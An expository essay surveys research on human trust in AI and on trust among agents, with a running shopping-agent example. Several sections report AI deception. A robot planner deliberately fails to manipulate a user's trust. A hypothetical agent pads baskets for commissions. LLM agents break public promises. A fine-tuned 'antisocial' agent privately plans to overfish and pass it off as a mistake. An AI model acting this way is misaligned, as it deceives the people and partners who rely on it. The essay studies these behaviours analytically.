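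Generosity and the fear of betrayal can make people trust machines more or less than humans, even when they think both are equally honest. When Ruth gave her neighbour and her agent the same 40 percent chance of being honest, trusting either was worth $10.80 in money, but the fear of betrayal made her choose the agent. Betrayal by the neighbour would hurt her as much as losing $3.52, so a 60 percent chance of it lowers the value of trusting him by $2.11, to $8.69. If she also got $1 worth of pleasure from helping him, she would still choose the agent, but $3 worth would raise the value of trusting him to $11.69, and she would choose him.

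So when Delle Foglie and colleagues find more trust in a machine, Schniter and colleagues find the same amount, and Dvorak and colleagues find less, their participants needn't have disagreed about how honest machines are. The results may also depend on the technology. Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, and people may expect something different from newer models. However, participants who had already used ChatGPT didn't react significantly better to it.

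### A more humanlike chatbot

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people trust a chatbot more if it seems human. In the study, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied its speed, wrote informally, and showed warmth and empathy. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Participants knew in both cases that they were talking to a language model.

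Participants rated the humanlike version of the chatbot 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness on a five-point scale and sent it more messages. But when they played a trust game with real stakes, they sent both versions practically the same amount of money. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small.

The researchers suggest that the friendlier chatbot gained no more trust because people didn't think it was more competent or intelligent. But competence hardly matters in a trust game. Another possible explanation is that the instructions told participants the AI wanted to get as many points as possible for itself. Anyone who took this literally should have sent it nothing, however pleasant the conversation had been. A friendly manner might have more effect on people who don't know what a chatbot is trying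 to do, such as most shoppers.

Questionnaire answers varied more by country. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that looked and wrote like a person but was not especially warm. Each country had only about 100 people per version, so the researchers treat these differences as exploratory.

Another study in the same paper shows a weakness of questionnaires. After 1,100 people in ten countries had talked to a chatbot, 75 percent gave it a high rating for being "conscious". But when asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. They mostly talked about how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how quickly it replied. People will rate a machine on almost any quality if a researcher asks them to, even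 one they hadn't been thinking about, and the same could happen with questions about its honesty or loyalty.

### Learning from losses

These games all ended after one decision, but Ruth uses her agent every week. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) had 148 people play 20 rounds with each of six partners. Some partners were presented as human and others as AI, but a program made each one return money 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. Participants had to learn each partner's rate from experience.

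Participants invested equally often in humans and AI at the start. As the game went on, they invested more often in AI, mainly because they were less likely to stop after a loss. After a gain, they treated humans and AI alike.

Tan and colleagues fitted a learning model to these choices. In such a model, a player has an expectation of how an investment will turn out, and adjusts it after each round:

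new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (result − old expectation).

The result can be coded as 1 if the partner returns money and 0 if not. A high learning rate means one result changes the participant's expectation a lot. The researchers estimated separate rates for gains and losses, and found a lower rate for losses with AI partners than with human partners. The rates for gains didn't differ significantly.

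Suppose Ruth expects both a human and an AI to be honest 60 percent of the time. Her learning rate for losses is 0.3 with the human and 0.15 with the AI. After one loss, her expectation falls to 42 percent for the human and 51 percent for the AI. If she stops trusting a partner once her expectation falls below 2/7 (about 29 percent), as in the yes-or-no game, she will give up on the human after three losses in a row and on the AI after five.

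Tan and colleagues describe trust in AI as more resilient, but one could also call it less well calibrated. People's investments in human partners fell more steeply when those partners rarely returned money, whereas with AI the return rate made no significant difference to how investment changed over time. Participants' choices also followed their expectations less closely with AI, so some of the extra investment may have been experimentation rather than trust.

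The result fits Schniter and colleagues' suggestion that people who get less angry at robots will put up with their failures for longer. Wu et al. (2016) similarly found, in another game, that people cooperated with humans and robots at about the same rate but grew to trust the robots more completely. A single-round experiment can't detect such a difference, because participants make their only decision before anyone has lost anything.

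### Trusting an adviser and taking the advice

People rate AI much more highly in the experiments on advice than in Dvorak and colleagues' games. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

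| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, out of 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Average donation suggested, if any | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

People rated the AI much more trustworthy than human advisers, but the differences in donations weren't significant. The donations are a poor test of the ratings, because human and AI advisers suggested almost the same amount. Even someone who trusted the AI completely and the human not at all had little reason to donate differently. The AI also endorsed people's plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and someone who follows an endorsement of her own plan donates what she already intended to.

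Participants rated whether the adviser was honest, competent, loyal and consistently gave its best answer, and the researchers averaged the four scores. The AI wrote 525 words per conversation and human advisers wrote about 65, so the AI's longer answers could have raised its average by suggesting more effort, without anyone thinking it more honest. Only 64 percent of people with a human adviser believed that the adviser was human, but the higher ratings for AI remained when the researchers looked only at those who did.

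In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, advice had more chance to make a difference. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for a particular answer. In the experiment that compared language models with human advisers, participants relied more on the models, accepting their answers 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for humans.

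But accepting an answer isn't quite the same as trusting the adviser, because a good argument can persuade someone who doesn't trust its author. The researchers also tested short hints that gave an answer without any argument, and these were much less persuasive than conversations. Someone who accepts such a hint is relying mostly on trust in its source, so hints may measure trust better than conversations do.

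Experience with the adviser mattered only if people found out whether it had been right. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation later accepted 67 percent of the answers from a model that had always been right, and 21 percent from one that had always been wrong. Tan and colleagues found a weaker response to a machine's record, perhaps because a partner that pays a quarter of the time is harder to spot than an adviser that is always wrong. Participants who didn't see the correct answers accepted 38 percent from the reliable model and 48 percent from the unreliable one, which the researchers found was no real difference. Ruth finds out whether her agent bought the right flour when she opens the bag, but she may never learn that another brand was 40 cents cheaper.

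## Building trust into multi-agent systems

Ruth's shopping agent also has to make decisions about trust. It may have to pay a seller before he ships the flour, or act on another program's report that a shop has the right brand in stock. It may also need information about how much Ruth trusts it. Ruth's agent is part of a multi-agent system, in which several agents, human or artificial, act on one another and on a shared environment. The system's designers have to decide what each agent should store about the others and whether its goals should take trust into account.

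### An agent that ignores trust

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, in *Trust and Cooperation*, argued in 2022 that leaving trust out of an agent's goals could damage a whole society. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A society gets much of its wealth from cooperation, and people who cooperate make themselves vulnerable to their partners.
2. They accept this vulnerability only if they trust their partners not to exploit it.
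3. Every agent chooses its actions using a simplified model of the world, and treats whatever the model omits as if it didn't matter.
4. An agent that maximises a utility with no place for trust will exploit a trusting partner whenever doing so pays.
5. The victims then trust less. If many agents behave like this, people cooperate less and have fewer resources for dealing with threats such as climate change.

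His main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and three years if both testify. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other gets four years. Testifying saves a year whatever the other does, so two prisoners who care only about their own sentences will serve three years each instead of one. Kuipers repairs the model by adding a point to a prisoner's utility for staying silent and subtracting a point for testifying.

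| | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of silence, before and after the repair | −1, 0 | −4, −3 |
| Utility of testifying, before and after the repair | 0, −1 | −3, −4 |

After the repair, silence is better in both columns.

An economist could reply that the problem lies in how the utility was defined, not in game theory itself. Kuipers mostly agrees. He calls a well-formulated game-theoretic model a valuable tool, and thinks a model has probably left something out if it leads everyone to a clearly worse outcome than they could have had.

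Kuipers's repair doesn't go far enough. The size of the bonus is arbitrary, and a prisoner who could save three years by testifying would still do it. A prisoner with the bonus also stays silent when his partner always testifies, so he is trustworthy but has no use for information about whether anyone else is. Kuipers points out that a good poker player has to judge how willing an opponent is to bluff, and that people choosing a partner need to make a similar judgement. An agent with the bonus would never need to make that judgement, and exploiters could keep taking advantage of it.

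A model can have the wrong utility function, but it can also leave out decisions that matter. Kuipers discusses a thought experiment in which a driverless car has to choose between killing pedestrians and killing its passengers. No utility function produces a good outcome at that point. A better model would include the earlier moment when the road narrowed and the car could have slowed down.

Step 5 is hard to address by changing what one agent wants for itself. In the repeated trust game, a trustee stays honest because his partner would otherwise stop trusting *him*. But if a betrayal makes buyers wary of sellers in general, other sellers bear most of the cost. Suppose 60 percent of sellers are honest, and buyers require at least a 54 percent chance of honesty, like the average trustor at Harvard. If programs that always cheat replace slightly more than one in ten sellers at random, the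 honest share falls below 54 percent. Buyers who can't tell sellers apart will then refuse them all, and each honest seller will get $10 instead of $15 from every encounter. No single program caused this, so none would have prevented it by protecting its own reputation.

### Scores and outcome matrices

Designers have tried several ways of representing trust, which differ mainly in what the agent stores.

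| Design | What the agent stores | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation score | A number for each partner | The partner's behaviour, or other agents' reports of it |
| Outcome matrix | What each party gains or loses from each combination of choices | A new situation, or a better prediction of the partner |
| Model of a user's trust | An estimate of how much the user trusts the machine | The machine's successes and failures, and how the user reacts |
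| Promises | What each agent has offered and accepted | New promises, and checks on whether agents keep them |

The computer scientist Stephen Marsh worked out an early scoring system in his 1994 doctoral thesis. His agent multiplies its general trust in a partner by how useful and how important the present situation is to it. It cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises with the risk and falls with the partner's apparent competence. Many later reputation systems simply count good and bad results. One common formula is

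score = (good results + 1)/(all results + 2),

which gives a newcomer 50 percent and moves towards the partner's actual record as results come in.

Suppose Ruth's agent pads 10 of her first 20 baskets, and she notices only one of them. She records 19 good baskets and one bad one, so the agent scores 20/22, or 91 percent, although it cheated her half the time. Other shoppers' ratings won't help much if they miss the same things. She also can't tell from the score whether the one bad basket came from clumsiness or a commission, or how the agent would behave with her savings. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* similarly argues that numerical models suit structured environments but miss the goals and intentions behind people's actions.

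An outcome matrix, the payoff table used in game theory, records more about the situation. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) uses one to help a robot recognise when a person is trusting it, without assuming that anyone is selfish or rational. As in the standard trust game, the trustor must do better by trusting than by refusing if the trustee honours her trust, and worse if he violates it. If she refuses, her outcome must hardly depend on what he does. She must also think it sufficiently likely that he will honour her trust. Unlike in the standard game, the trustee doesn't need to be tempted to violate that trust, so the two friends carrying a piano count as trusting each other.

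To test these conditions, the researchers turned matrices into short stories about investing, hiring or finding a way out, and asked 128 people whether a character's choice showed trust. People's answers matched the conditions 93 percent of the time when a story met them but only 66 percent when it didn't, so people evidently see trust in some cases that don't meet the conditions.

A robot can also misjudge people's trust if it assumes that everyone who follows it trusts it. In another of the group's experiments, participants could earn a bonus by getting through an online maze quickly, with a robot as an optional guide. After it guided them badly, they reported less trust in it, but many used it again because they thought a bad guide was better than none. When the task was to survive a simulated emergency, participants' decisions matched their reported trust much more closely.

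Recognising trust is also different from honouring it. On Karen Jones's account, a trustworthy person sees that someone is counting on her and treats this as a reason to act. Wagner and colleagues' framework could enable a machine to see that someone is counting on it, but a machine with the utility Kuipers worries about could use that ability to choose the best moment to cheat.

### Estimating how much a user trusts the machine

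Other roboticists treat a person's trust as a hidden quantity that the machine has to estimate. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) surveys these models. One of them, OPTIMo, continually updates its estimate of a supervisor's trust based on how well the robot performs and how often the supervisor takes over.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) went further and let the robot plan around its estimate of the person's trust. In the task, a person and a robot clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object herself.

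| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

By the betting formula, she should let the robot take the glass only if she thinks it has at least a 75 percent (9/12) chance of success, and the can only if she thinks it has at least a 67 percent chance. She should let it take a bottle however little she trusts it, because she loses nothing if it fails.

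The model represents her trust as a single number, which shifts after each success, failure or intervention:

new trust = *α* × old trust + *β* + random variation.

The values of *α* and *β* depend on which of the three outcomes occurred, and the researchers estimated them from the trust ratings that 222 people gave after every move. The robot can't observe her trust level directly, so it has to infer it from whether she steps in. It learned to move the bottles first, to build her trust before reaching for the glass. In tests with 201 people online and 20 people with a real robot, participants stepped in less often than with a robot that went straight for the most valuable object.

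When the researchers assumed that the robot was likely to drop the glass, its best plan was to deliberately fail with a bottle if the user trusted it too much, so that she would step in and save the glass. This calibrates her trust in one sense, but it gives her false evidence about how well the robot handles bottles. The robot couldn't speak, whereas a shopping agent could tell Ruth that it is bad at choosing fish.

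Chen and colleagues assume that the person and the robot want the same thing, which leaves only the robot's ability in doubt. That assumption is reasonable for clearing a table. But if Ruth's agent earns commissions, it could use the same method to detect when she has stopped reading the receipts. Even without commissions, a robot that plans around a person's trust may learn to manipulate that person. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes earlier work in which this happened. One simulated user did the opposite of whatever a distrusted robot advised, so the robot could have got its way by advising the opposite of what it wanted.

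In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) used data from 51 people to build a more detailed model, in which good and bad performance can change trust by different amounts. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) had people and robots learn about each other's intentions and abilities, which improved the team's performance and people's trust. But Rezaei Khavas and colleagues point out that most models fit one kind of robot or task, so nobody can say which is most accurate. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), recent reviews still find no agreed way to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately over repeated interactions.

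A machine may also have to decide how far to trust the people it works with. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) had 54 people collect products with artificial teammates in a simulated supermarket. They looked for behaviour that might reveal a person's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues proposed for human trustees. Helping with a teammate's task, for example, may be a sign of benevolence. Such signs mattered, but people's trustworthiness depended mainly on their strategy for the game and on the benefits and drawbacks they expected from each task. A machine could therefore mistake a refusal for a lack of benevolence when the request only came at a bad time.

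### Promises as records

*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) starts from what agents offer to do. In promise theory, which Burgess proposed in 2004 for managing large computer systems, an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour, and a promise has no effect until another agent accepts it. Ruth's agent can promise to order plain flour, but not that the shop will pack it or the courier will bring it.

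Trust then has two parts. An agent stores an assessment of how well another keeps its promises, and uses it to decide whether to deal with that agent and how often to check on it. Burgess proposes that the rate of checking should rise with the square root of the shortfall in trustworthiness, so that four times the shortfall means checking twice as often. He bases the square root on an analogy with kinetic energy, and the rule would need testing on people or programs. Han and colleagues used repeated games to model the same idea that trust saves the effort of checking.

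A list of promises would help Ruth more than a score when the wrong flour arrives. She could see whether her agent ordered the wrong kind, the shop packed the wrong one or the courier mixed up two parcels. Burgess calculates that the number of promises needed for full assurance grows with the square of the number of intermediaries, so the list gets long. He accepts that people often trust because keeping track would be too much work.

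The list would still not cover the padded basket if the agent never promised to ignore commissions. A designer could add that promise, but would have to think of it first. Katherine Hawley's account of trust has a similar difficulty with unstated commitments.

Burgess also puts the responsibility on Ruth. Under his Downstream Principle, a user whose provider breaks a promise "only has its own policy to blame", because it could have found a second provider or planned for the failure. This is sensible advice for someone running a data centre, but in Ruth's case it leaves out what made a padded basket different from a late delivery. Burgess treats blame for bad intentions as a human judgement outside the system, so the system takes no account of her resentment and the company learns nothing from it.

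### Language models that make promises

Now that agents can use ordinary language, promises written in it have become more practical. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* examined whether language models can follow the trust between two people. The researchers gave GPT-4o a definition of trust based on willingness, competence and safety, then five conversations between a professor and a student who hoped to do a PhD with him. After each conversation, they asked the model what each person wanted, how much the two trusted each other and how they could build more trust.

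GPT-4o described trust as growing while the student did good work and as strained after he missed a second deadline without asking for help. It also attributed advice to the professor that he hadn't given. The researchers discuss these answers as case studies and don't score them against human judgements. The answers suggest that a model can apply a definition of trust to a story, but they don't show how it would treat a partner of its own.

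In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they say they will do. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement of what it would do, and then acted.

| Model | Lowest share of announcements broken | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
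| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

These figures come from groups in which all five agents used the same model. Each model's honesty depended heavily on the game, so a single honesty score per model would be misleading. In the games where agents broke the most announcements, over 90 percent of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. But the model also wrote those plans, and they may not reflect how it reached its decision.

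Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt the other agents. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke nearly all their announcements. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00 each, while the Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones and earned 2.99. A system that scored agents only on keeping promises would have rated both groups poorly, even though the Llama agents' choices benefited one another. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) found the opposite problem with judging agents by earnings, which don't show how often a model betrays a cooperative partner in a repeated trust game.

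When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. So an agent that stores promises also needs to know whether its partner treats them as binding.

### How trust between agents forms and breaks

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much agents pay to check each other. In the game, four agents are locked in a room, and each knows the answer to a puzzle that gives one quarter of a password. An agent can pay one of its four coins to check another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers in a round, a randomly chosen agent dies.

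Three agents used the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. The agents played a series of games and remembered earlier ones. For comparison, Chen ran games with agents that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game |
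|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the four larger models checked 58 to 85 percent less than without memory. Chen interprets this drop as trust, and some of it probably is. But memory also lets agents learn that the rest of the team is competent and that somebody usually volunteers early. One Opus agent justified its choice partly by noting that everyone had been escaping in a single round, which leaves little time for checking anyone.

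The last two columns are a better test because they differ only in the scripted partner's record. One early mistake by the partner nearly tripled the number of checks GPT-5.1 made and more than quadrupled Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but did not change Sonnet's.

The models also differed in whom they checked. After the mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 percent of its checks at the partner that had made it, compared with 7 percent when it ran without memory. The two Claude models kept aiming about a quarter of theirs at that partner. Chen concludes that the Claude models became wary of the whole team, which fits Opus but not Sonnet, whose total number of checks didn't rise.

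Chen also had the partner fail twice after three good games had given the agents time to trust it. Opus's checks rose from 1.33 to 2.51 per game and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87. Trust came back more slowly than it had formed. The timing of the failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its later checks at the partner when it had failed in the first two games, but only 24 percent when it had failed in games one and five. A reputation score that counts failures would be the same for both records. These comparisons use five runs for each model with the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

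GPT-5.1 kept the most coins in every version of the experiment, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the fewest. In the versions with failures, 99 percent of the deaths among Flash agents happened because nobody had volunteered. Constant checking can therefore be dangerous, but agents in this game die if they hesitate, so the design was bound to favour those that trust quickly. With a reliable partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 3.79 coins and Sonnet kept 3.08. When the partner failed in the first two games, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 1.92 and Sonnet kept 2.71. A designer choosing between these two models would have to know how often partners fail.

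### What models expect others to repay

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied what 20 language models expect from a trustee. They showed a model five past exchanges from a trust game and asked what share of the money the next trustee would return. They used its answer to generate five new exchanges, showed these to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. Each round passes very little information to the next, so the starting examples soon stop affecting the answers, which settle around the model's default expectation.

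Human trustees in trust games return about 37 percent on average. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. A model may not need much insight into people to match this pattern, since the models were prompted to imagine being a behavioural economist and their training data probably included material on trust games.

A model that expects trustees to be honest may also not be honest as a trustee itself. The researchers report trustee behavior only for GPT-4.1. Its expectations predicted its own returns with a correlation of 0.82, but the human averages did equally well, and assuming every rate of return was equally likely still gave 0.79. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much most of these models would return as trustees.

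GPT-4.1's predictions depended on the trustor's warmth and competence. It predicted that a trustee would return about 18 percent to a trustor who was neither warm nor competent, 20 percent to one who was only competent, 35 percent to one who was only warm, and 45 percent to one who was both. If an agent acted on such predictions, a trustor could get more money back by describing herself as warm.

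### How descriptions of people change a model's trust

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on thousands of invented articles, reports and forum posts about why people use AI assistants. Each set of documents covered the same tasks, but the users in one set mostly wanted to help others, while those in another mostly wanted to exploit them. The researchers call the resulting models prosocial and antisocial.

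The antisocial model attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models. Yet it was also the most likely to help with malicious requests.

In a trust game with $10 and tripled transfers, the researchers told the models that another player had treated ten previous partners well. The antisocial model sent $7.30 if that player was an ordinary person but only $3.70 if he was a regular user of AI assistants. The prosocial model sent about $8.60 to either. Asked separately what an AI user would return if he received the full transfer, both models predicted about $15 for their $10. Anyone who expected that return and wanted to earn as much as possible would send everything. The models' predictions about behaviour therefore don't explain the gap between them, just as Dunning and colleagues found that people's beliefs don't fully explain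 whom they trust.

The antisocial model also sent much less when a person, rather than a random device, decided the return. After ten exchanges with very low returns, it sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a device with the same record. This looks like an extreme case of betrayal aversion, but sending $7.19 was a poor bet given the device's record. A second model, OLMo, showed a smaller gap after the same training, sending $1.50 to a person and $3.50 to a device.

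A human trustor who behaved like this might be trying to avoid the hurt of betrayal. The language model could have learned the pattern from human writing and reproduce it without being able to feel hurt. Its choices show that it treats people and devices differently, which a designer needs to know before letting it handle money. But we can't tell from these choices whether it trusts in Baier's sense or Holton's, because those accounts depend on what it relies on and how it would feel if a partner let it down.

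Some of the behaviour was also erratic. When shown three exchanges in which a person had exploited others, the prosocial model sent him nothing, but when shown ten such exchanges, it sent him $4.30. A person with a settled attitude to strangers would be unlikely to do that.

Kumar and colleagues then tested a worry similar to Kuipers's about exploiters. Five agents share a lake containing 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the stock can last indefinitely if each agent takes 10 tons.

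| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Four ordinary agents and one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four ordinary agents and one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial agents | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

A single antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average in the first month. That leaves 36.7 tons, which double to 73.4. Even if everyone then took 10 tons a month, the lake would be empty in the third month, so the others had to cut their own catches to make up for that agent's large first catch.

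This supports Kuipers's claim that one exploiter can ruin cooperation for everybody, but it complicates his account of the cause. The researchers gave every agent the same goal, to earn as much as possible from fishing in the long term. The goal didn't mention trust, yet the ordinary agents still looked after the lake. The antisocial agent's behavior seems to have depended more on what it had learned about people than on its instructions. The training may also have changed the goals it pursued, since it scored higher on tests of manipulative and callous traits.

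Better records would have been of limited help to the other agents. In one run, the antisocial agent, called Luke, took 30 tons in the first month and agreed to a limit of 10. His private plan for the second month was to take 12 and pass it off as a mistake. Across all the runs, antisocial agents exceeded their limit in 82 percent of the months after they had promised one. The other agents could see every catch, and in Luke's run they objected each time, but they had no way to stop him from fishing.
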